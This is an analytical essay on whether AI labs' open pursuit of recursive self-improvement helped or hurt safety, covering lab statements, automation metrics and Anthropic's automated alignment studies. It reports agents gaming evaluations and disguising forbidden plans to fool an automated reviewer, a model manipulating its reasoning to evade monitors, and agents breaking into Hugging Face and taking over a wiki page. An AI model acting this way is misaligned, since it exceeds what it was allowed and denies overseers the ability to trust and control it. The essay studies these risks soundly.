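# Did AI companies' open pursuit of recursive self-improvement help or hurt AI safety?

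## What the companies have said they are building

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time mainly mathematicians, philosophers and science fiction writers discussed it. Those who worried about it saw it as the point at which humans might lose control of AI. Between 2023 and 2026 the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, began to plan for it openly, measure their progress towards it and, in OpenAI's case, give dates for it. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. The other labs that matter most here are Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes Claude, and Google DeepMind.

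### How the loop works

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and Good concluded that this process would leave human minds far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was willing to tell them how to control it. Such a machine is now usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

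Good showed that better machines could keep coming, but not that they would come faster and faster. If a lab needs twelve months to produce a new generation of AI, and each generation doubles the speed of research, the result is an explosion. The next generation takes six months, the one after that three, and the whole infinite series fits inside two years. But if each generation is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two doublings cancel and every generation takes twelve months. If the difficulty grows faster than the speed of research, progress slows down even though machines are doing all the research. Nobody has settled which case applies.

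Good also pictured a machine surpassing every human before the loop began. Instead, AI systems became useful to AI researchers while still worse than them at much of the job. As a result, the companies now have a partial form of RSI, in which people choose the problems and judge the results while AI systems write much of the code and run many of the experiments. In full RSI, people would no longer need to direct the work.

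Partial and full RSI differ more than the terms suggest, because of a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster than people did, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the job goes about nine times faster. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the job would go only ten times faster, because people would still do the remaining tenth at the old pace. *When AI builds itself*, an essay Anthropic published in June 2026, describes this effect at the company, where human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing more code. In full RSI, people would no longer do any of the work, and Anthropic expects the supply of computing power ("compute") and the discovery of more efficient methods to set the pace instead.

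Speed matters for safety because checking takes time. Alignment researchers, who try to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, have to test a model, find out what is wrong with it and fix it. Legislators take longer still. If new generations arrive faster than anyone can examine the old ones, a lab has to skip some of the checking or hand it to AI. Anthropic already hands some of it to an automated Claude reviewer, which reads proposed changes to the company's code. After looking back at past incidents on its Claude website, Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. The company also worries that the occasional misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown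 Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks increase.

The standard reply is that an AI system able to do AI research can do alignment research too. OpenAI based its first public plan for automated research on this reply. It is true, but it helps only if alignment work speeds up at least as much as the rest of AI research, and alignment may well be the area where it is hardest to tell a good result from one that merely looks good.

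### The statements, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, whose goal was to build a roughly human-level "automated alignment researcher". The team planned to build one, test it, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, and the team gave itself four years. Sutskever and Leike wrote in the announcement that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They did not propose to automate AI research in general, but a system that can do alignment research can probably do a lot of other AI research, because most of the skills, such as writing training code, running experiments and interpreting the results, are the same. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and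 OpenAI dissolved the team.

In April 2025 OpenAI listed the same ability as a hazard when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy in which it names dangerous capabilities and commits to certain steps when a model reaches them. It made "AI self-improvement" one of the three categories it tracks, alongside cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and set two thresholds for it. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI proposed two possible signs of this: a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of progress taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. At Critical, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which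 makes this an unusually precise warning.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a lighter tone two months later in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that people were already using AI tools to help create better AI. He granted that this was different from a system updating its own code with no human involved, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman gave no figures, but he was now describing RSI as something that had already started in some form.

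On 28 October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set two targets in a presentation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, they wanted a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028. Altman added in a post on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI models. He also wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" at the goal, and that it was disclosing the goal in the public interest because the potential effects were so large. Neither his post nor The Decoder's account gives a measurement by which an outsider could tell whether a system counted as an intern.

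OpenAI, which had set a date for its automated researcher, published a warning about the same technology the following month. In *AI progress and recommendations*, the company called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and said that studying alignment could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approached systems capable of RSI.

In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that an automated AI researcher was a few years away. He was more guarded at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could close without a human in it, and that such a system would carry risks. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate than natural science, because a machine can check the answers without anyone having to run an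 experiment. He also took it for granted that all the labs were working on the loop, in effect stating an aim for the whole industry.

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, was the longest account any lab had given up to that point. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm on AI's effects on society. They define RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and add "We are not there yet". They also write that RSI is not inevitable, and give no date for it. Most of the essay describes progress.

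In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the newest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

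The essay's experiments are more informative than its counts. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic concedes that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so the comparison between models means more than the 52-fold figure. In a second experiment, the company gave Claude-based agents an open problem in alignment, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.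 However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Full RSI would also need judgement about what to try next, and Anthropic's evidence for that is weaker than its headline number suggests. The company chose 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the human had done. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of November 2025. On a separate set of 127 moments where the human's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The trend between models is evidence that they are improving, but not that Claude has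 better research judgement than the people it works for.

Favaro and Clark end with three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people keep setting the direction, or full recursive self-improvement arrives. They think the evidence points to the second, and say their greatest uncertainty is how alignment would go in the third. They argue that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and expect that Anthropic would do so if other labs near the frontier verifiably did the same. They think a pause by one lab would mostly change who is in front.

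OpenAI restated its aim the same month in a plan called *Built for broad benefit* (2026). Altman and Pachocki put an automated AI researcher first among three company goals, ahead of speeding up the economy and giving everyone a personal AI. They expected AI research by AI to become the determining factor in the pace of progress within a few years, and they rejected "entirely automating everything" as unfulfilling and dangerous. Their description of March 2028 had softened. They wrote that by then AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research in tandem with its own researchers, which is a good deal less than an autonomous researcher running its own projects.

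OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, keeps the aim of an automated researcher by March 2028 but adds the words "under human supervision". It also declares that OpenAI met its intern target, which was due that month. It defines an intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI published this definition only after setting the target, and it judged the result by its own measurements. Its figures fit the definition loosely. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. Interns do need help, so this does not refute the claim, but it shows how modest the claim is.

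The rest of the progress report describes how OpenAI's researchers spend their days. In mid-August they were getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing code, running it and correcting it. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although its compute had also grown. Traffic had fallen on an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Attendance had declined at several teams' help sessions, and one team had dropped its sessions to spend the time on other improvements. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

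OpenAI warned that it does not yet know how to get all the way to full RSI safely, and cannot assume that alignment work will keep pace. It pointed out that it had already stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. The company also reported that when it tightened security around GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, on 7 August, the computing power going to Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in the following week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total barely changed. Pachocki published an essay calling for a slowdown at the same time, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed with one of his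 own on 12 September.

Google's leaders appear to have taken up the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in October 2026, though the evidence is second-hand. In a piece titled *2027*, the pseudonymous blogger therandomarchivist quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. The blogger also reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors two weeks later that he expected RSI to speed up the company's work further over the coming year. If the quotations are accurate, both men were reporting progress to an audience that would have welcomed it.

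### One term, several meanings

The companies mean different things by RSI. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that builds its successor with no human help, so in its usage RSI has not happened. OpenAI's 2025 framework used the term in much the same way, to mean fully automated AI research, which marked the Critical level. By September 2026 OpenAI was writing of "progress toward RSI" and reserving "full RSI" for the end state. Its November 2026 report described RSI as AI helping to speed up the development of its own next generations, according to a summary on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). RSI in that sense has plainly begun. Brin's treadmill seems to refer to this broader kind of RSI.

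AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean different things. If a researcher asks an agent to write and run an experiment for the next model, Anthropic would not call that RSI, OpenAI would now count it as a sign of RSI, and Altman in 2025 would have called it larval RSI. So when one company announces RSI and another says it has not arrived, their statements don't show which is ahead.

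The loose use of the term also makes it unclear what a company is aiming for. OpenAI wrote in September that progress towards "aligned RSI" is important for its mission. In November, according to iXBT, it stressed that calling on labs to report signs of RSI did not mean that it intended to pursue fully autonomous AI development. These positions are consistent if OpenAI wants partial RSI and has not decided about full RSI. But each improvement in partial RSI brings full RSI closer, and the only stopping point OpenAI has described in any detail is the Critical threshold of 2025.

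### How much of the research AI now does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs report how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates its compute. On the first measure, Anthropic's figure for August was 26%, the share of the work that Claude "leads", according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), and none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. The 26% is therefore a measure of partial recursive self-improvement, and it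 does not mean that Claude accounts for a quarter of Anthropic's progress.

OpenAI's newest figures date from 18 November 2026 and appear in a second report with the same main title as the September one, *Research acceleration* (2026). The table shows these figures beside earlier values.

| Measure at OpenAI | Earlier value | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
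| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Eight-hour days of agent work per researcher, per day | 0.5 (May) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| The same for the heaviest-using tenth | over $7,000 (mid-August) | about $23,000 |

The averages combine very different success rates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents' success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs already under way and 25% for writing software for the systems that serve models to users. Infobae gives 35% for launching training runs. OpenAI cautions that part of the rise since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. The last three rows of the table measure use, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing of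 value still adds to all three.

The success rates at both companies are also less reliable because AI graded the work. OpenAI's September report used an agent to classify whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude's coding sessions. AI grading is probably unavoidable with so many sessions, and the trend over time may still hold, but I would put more weight on the direction than on any single percentage.

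In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses the same data to argue against the more dramatic forecasts. He says records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show abilities far below what benchmark scores suggest. The length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular extrapolations predicted. OpenAI's own measure of results also suggests modest acceleration. iXBT reports that on OpenAI's version of a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI, the frontier models it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Agent work per researcher rose elevenfold in five months, while the index is climbing perhaps a sixth faster. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and this autumn's work will show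 up only in later models. An outside review by the nonprofit METR found a larger acceleration at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic's own analysis would follow within weeks.

People still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. Those who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights, Infobae reports. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

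OpenAI also asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its newest internal model or with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. All but one chose the newest model. The question closely resembles the High threshold for self-improvement in the 2025 framework, and therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI has classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High in that category.

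## Pursuing the goal and being open about it are two questions

The claim that open pursuit of RSI helped AI safety can mean that it was better than not pursuing RSI, or that it was better than pursuing RSI just as hard without saying so. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite answers. A driver who speeds through a village while honking is less dangerous than one who speeds without honking, but more dangerous than one who slows down.

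Critics mostly object to the pursuit itself. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards self-improving superintelligence, as Conitzer recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). More disclosure would not have answered Coxon's complaint, which was about the race. The worry is common among specialists. Of the 25 leading AI researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, according to Lermen (2026).

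Defenders mostly argue for being open about the goal. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results persuaded him that machines meaningfully smarter than people would arrive in his lifetime, and he and a colleague wondered how to alert everyone else. Altman gave a similar reason for publishing OpenAI's target dates. Both men were explaining why OpenAI should talk about what it is building, and a critic could agree with them about that and still want the company to stop building it.

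### Open about what?

A company can be open about its aim, its progress, its methods or its evidence on safety without being open about the rest.

OpenAI disclosed its aim when it set a date for an automated researcher, and its progress when it published how much work its agents do. The public can debate an aim once it is disclosed, but people outside the company need progress figures to judge how soon that debate will become urgent.

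Methods are harder to be open about, because the details that let outsiders check research usually let them copy it too. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, note that several industrial labs have moved away from open AI research. They suspect that companies sometimes cite misuse when their real motive is competition, though they accept that some results need careful handling. Publishing safety methods can raise the same problem. Anthropic has released the software its AI agents use for alignment research so that others can align their own models. Someone could presumably replace its safety tests with capability tests and use much of the same software to make models more capable.

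To decide whether a company should go on, outsiders would most need evidence on safety. OpenAI set itself a high standard in a footnote to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), where it wrote that solving alignment includes convincing the machine learning and safety community that it has been solved. Meeting that standard means publishing bad news too. Anthropic published bad news when it assessed the cybersecurity incidents involving Claude and admitted that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment that severe. OpenAI's record in September 2026 was more mixed. It published detailed figures on its progress within days of the discovery that it had kept quiet about another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki page, as Kahn reported.

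The argument that openness serves as a warning is mainly about disclosing progress and safety evidence, which can change what the public and governments do. The main objection to openness is that rivals can adopt the aims and methods a company discloses.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% if no company pursues RSI fast, 20% if companies pursue it fast and silently, and 15% if they pursue it just as fast but openly, because people get some warning. Open pursuit then lowers the risk by five percentage points compared with silent pursuit, but raises it by ten compared with no fast pursuit.

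So far the example takes the pursuit as given, but openness could make it more likely by drawing in money and rivals. Suppose the chance of fast pursuit is 60% if everyone keeps quiet and 90% if companies announce the goal.

| | Chance of fast pursuit | Risk with fast pursuit | Risk without it | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 60% | 20% | 5% | 14% |
| Openness | 90% | 15% | 5% | 14% |

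The total in the first row is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%, and in the second it is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 5% = 14%. The warning still makes the pursuit safer, but the extra pursuit exactly cancels that benefit.

Fast pursuit adds 15 points of risk in silence and 10 in the open, so openness lowers the total risk as long as it makes pursuit less than 1.5 times as likely. If openness raised the chance of pursuit only from 60% to 70%, the total would fall to 12%. If the warning moved governments to act and cut the chance to 40%, the total would be 9%.

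The effect of openness also depends on how likely companies were to pursue the goal fast in silence. If that chance was already above two thirds, openness could not have multiplied it by one and a half, because the result would exceed 100%. On these numbers, people who think the pursuit was coming anyway should favour openness, while those who think it was still in doubt have reason to hesitate. Nobody has measured these quantities, and people who agree about the value of a warning can still disagree about whether giving it was wise.

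### The argument that the pursuit pays for itself

The example also assumes that fast pursuit is riskier. Some defenders dispute that because they expect automated safety research to offset some of the danger. On the numbers above, that research would have to lower the risk of open pursuit from 15% to below 5%. Alternatively, the 5% might be too low, because somebody will build very capable AI sooner or later, and human alignment researchers working without AI's help may not be ready when it comes.

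OpenAI gives this as part of its reason for automating research, and adds that AI could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents, though it says these benefits don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid RSI. Pachocki calls the need for defensive systems the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Kahn finds the argument circular, because the proposed response to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular if someone else will build a dangerous system regardless. But OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so some of the danger comes from the company that would build the defences.

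Jeff Clune, who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to work on self-improving AI, defends the pursuit more directly. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he first argues that superintelligence could cure diseases, create abundance and spare the environment, and that these benefits outweigh the dangers. That may be a reason to accept more risk, but it is not a claim that the pursuit makes AI safer. His safety argument is that self-improving methods can search for a model's faults and help to patch them. He points to tools that he and his colleagues have worked on, such as Rainbow Teaming, which generates many kinds of hostile prompts to see which ones make a model fail. These are good examples of automated safety work, but the researchers built them without a system that designs its own successor, so a lab can apparently get much of this benefit without RSI.

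Clune also believes that somebody will build self-improving AI regardless. Conitzer, a game theorist and AI researcher, has worked out when that belief is a reason to join in. In his game, each of two players gains 1 by starting RSI, and RSI does expected damage to both. Suppose the damage is 1.5 and a second project adds no further danger, because RSI is either ruinous whoever starts it or harmless. If both players hold back, each scores 0. If one or both start, each player who starts scores −0.5, and a player who holds back while the other starts scores −1.5. So each should start if it expects the other to, and hold back if it expects the other to hold back. Both prefer the outcome in which neither starts, and they can reach it if each trusts the other to hold back. If each project instead brings its own danger, so that the damage adds up, a player does better to hold back whatever the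 other does.

### What Anthropic's automated researchers achieved

Anthropic has run the most direct test of whether AI can do useful alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with a harmful request). For each fault, the agents had to retrain a small, publicly available model to misbehave less.

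Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the scores, and tried again. The agents could read each other's results, but they could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model and never saw the test questions.

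Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. For example, a method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also excluded methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

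Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test hidden from the agents. The methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's most striking figure is for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. But the 20% is the average of six people's proposals, while the 85% comes from the best methods the agents found. Anthropic puts Claude's advantage over the best human proposal at 20%. Each researcher also had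 one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the result, and they do not treat it as a direct comparison with the researchers.

Their test of human guidance is more informative. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose the direction in 30 others, and found no real difference in performance. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. So when a fault already has good tests, AI can search for remedies cheaply and with little direction.

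The final experiment came closer to RSI. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That is impressive, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5, which was optimising for the same audit that produced the score. The two models were also only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, and alignment is harder when the successor is far more capable than its supervisor.

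A monitor read the records of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result. The 2.4% is a minimum because it includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of it, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Pachocki reports that this is already changing at OpenAI, where GPT-6 Astra can manipulate its written reasoning and some models can finish complex tasks without writing any.

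### Whether capabilities would gain more

The August study measured only alignment, so it cannot show whether alignment would keep up with capabilities. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which introduced the company's earlier experiment in April, opens by asking whether models can help alignment researchers as much as they help to build their own successors, which is the right question. To answer it, a study would need to have the same agents work on both alignment and capabilities, with a common measure of progress, and neither study did this.

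Capabilities may gain more than alignment, partly because they are easier to measure. A lab can time a training program to see whether it runs faster, but to find out whether a model is honest, it needs a test that the model cannot pass by merely appearing honest. Chen and colleagues think alignment could also improve more slowly because some faults take longer to study. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each trial took half an hour, but a harder fault might appear only after a model had worked alone for days, and researchers might need many such runs to see it reliably. New or rare faults may have no test at all, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise.

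In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment could go wrong even if the AI has no secret wish to sabotage the research, because much of the work is too vague for anyone to supervise well. People and agents could miss the same systematic errors in work that looks finished, and a lab would then train its next model in the false belief that it was safe. If the research had found no solution, people would at least know that it had failed. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between vague work and work that can be tested, and chose their ten faults partly because fixed tests, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide whether a remedy works. Their success is therefore weak evidence about the vaguer research that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

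The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a broader objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He argues that RSI would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, which include technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. Automated alignment researchers could help with the technical research but could do much less for a parliament that needs a year to pass a law. Ord adds that RSI would bring bigger jumps between one model and the next, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems, and that a single misaligned AI could corrupt all its successors. He mentions these dangers briefly before a mathematical argument and does not estimate their size.

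One possible remedy is a minimum testing period between AI generations. Ord shows mathematically that, even in theory, AI ability can become infinite in a finite time only if the time each round of the loop takes shrinks towards zero. If a regulator required a month of testing between generations, each round would take at least a month, making that kind of explosion impossible. Growth could still be extremely fast, but the time spent on safety would limit the pace, whether or not AI did the testing.

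Conitzer doubts that anyone can automate alignment research completely. If people hand it over entirely, their last alignment work is building the AI that takes over the research, and they have to get that system right with the understanding they have at that point. He thinks an automated process would be better than nothing if RSI went ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". His objection has much less force against partial automation, which is what Anthropic has tested, because people keep checking the results and can change course.

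### What became of OpenAI's alignment team

Even if AI can speed up safety research, a company has to devote computing power to that research. OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment team was the first large test of whether a company would, and it went badly. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. One source said that nobody had told the team how the 20% would be calculated. It could have meant 20% every year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with most of the total coming in the fourth.

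OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the work would become part of OpenAI's wider research. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike had said publicly that his team sometimes struggled for compute. The sources disagreed mainly about timing. Most said the shortage grew worse after the board briefly fired Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start.

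The team never built an automated alignment researcher, so its end is not evidence that the idea fails, and the idea survived. In December 2023 the team published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, and Anthropic gave its agents a similar problem in 2026. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a co-author of Anthropic's August study, was among the safety researchers Fortune (2024) listed as having left OpenAI after Leike and Sutskever. The episode does show that a company can announce that it will automate safety research, call the work vital, and then give the chips to something else. AI researchers at $4 an hour make the work cheaper, but testing remedies on the largest models still takes a lot of compute, and safety teams have to compete with product teams for it.

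A similar question came up in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI denied this, saying that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, so the dispute is mostly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Neither account shows how much compute the work receives.

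### Keeping people in the research

Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, think companies should build AI that is good at doing research with people, instead of trying to remove people from AI research. They call this "co-improvement". Developers would design tests of how well an AI helps a person choose a problem, plan an experiment or find out why a result went wrong, and then train models to do better on those tests, as they have done with programming.

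Weston and Foerster expect collaboration between people and AI to be safer because people could correct the course at every step, while an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal. They also expect it to be faster, because people and AI are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs took human researchers a great deal of effort and many dead ends, which they argue a good collaborator could reduce.

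In the August study, guidance from experienced researchers did not improve the agents' results, which counts against the claim about speed wherever a reliable test exists. The study fits the proposal better at an earlier stage, when people chose the ten faults and decided what would count as fixing them, without the agents. The advantage of having people involved may not last. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake humans on more and more tasks, and people working at human speed would then slow the research. That could benefit safety, but a company in a race would see it as a disadvantage.

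The proposal is also closer to what the labs now say than it first appears. Weston and Foerster concede that, like the approach they reject, successful co-improvement would end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Kahn reports that Pachocki says the core challenge is to automate AI research while keeping people part of the process. The practical difference is in what companies train for and reward. A lab that measures success by how long its agents can work without help is training for autonomy, even if a person signs off on the results.

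That signature may be a weak check anyway. Conitzer compares it to a judge's bail decision when an opaque program has labelled the person high-risk. He doubts that the judge will often go against the label, even though the program is simple and the judge has years of experience. A researcher would find it even harder to reject the next step proposed by an AI that is better at research than she is and can argue for its own plan.

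## Openness compared with secret development

An AI system that does AI research is useful to a lab even if nobody outside ever hears of it. The lab can run the system on its own chips, for its own staff, and sell customers something weaker. People who defend openness therefore don't need to show that pursuing RSI is safe, only that pursuing it silently would be worse. Their argument runs like this:

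1. The labs would have worked on automating AI research whether or not they said so.
2. If they had done it in secret, nobody outside could have checked the work.
3. A lab that states its aim tells outsiders where to look.
4. So stating the aim lowers the risk.

The conclusion also depends on how much extra pursuit the announcement causes, as it did with the invented numbers above. Even apart from that, the three premises are less certain than they seem.

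### What the labs would have done anyway

The claim that the labs would have pursued RSI without announcing it is most plausible for partial RSI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. They didn't need a public goal to do that, since the tools existed and saved time.

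The best evidence of what people in the labs were thinking comes from the interviews in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before OpenAI set its target dates for an automated research intern and an automated researcher. All seven interviewees then at frontier labs reported regular discussions of recursive improvement at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions.

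The interviewees also described a strong commercial motive. A former lab researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. A lab that believed this would want to automate its research whether or not it could publicize the work.

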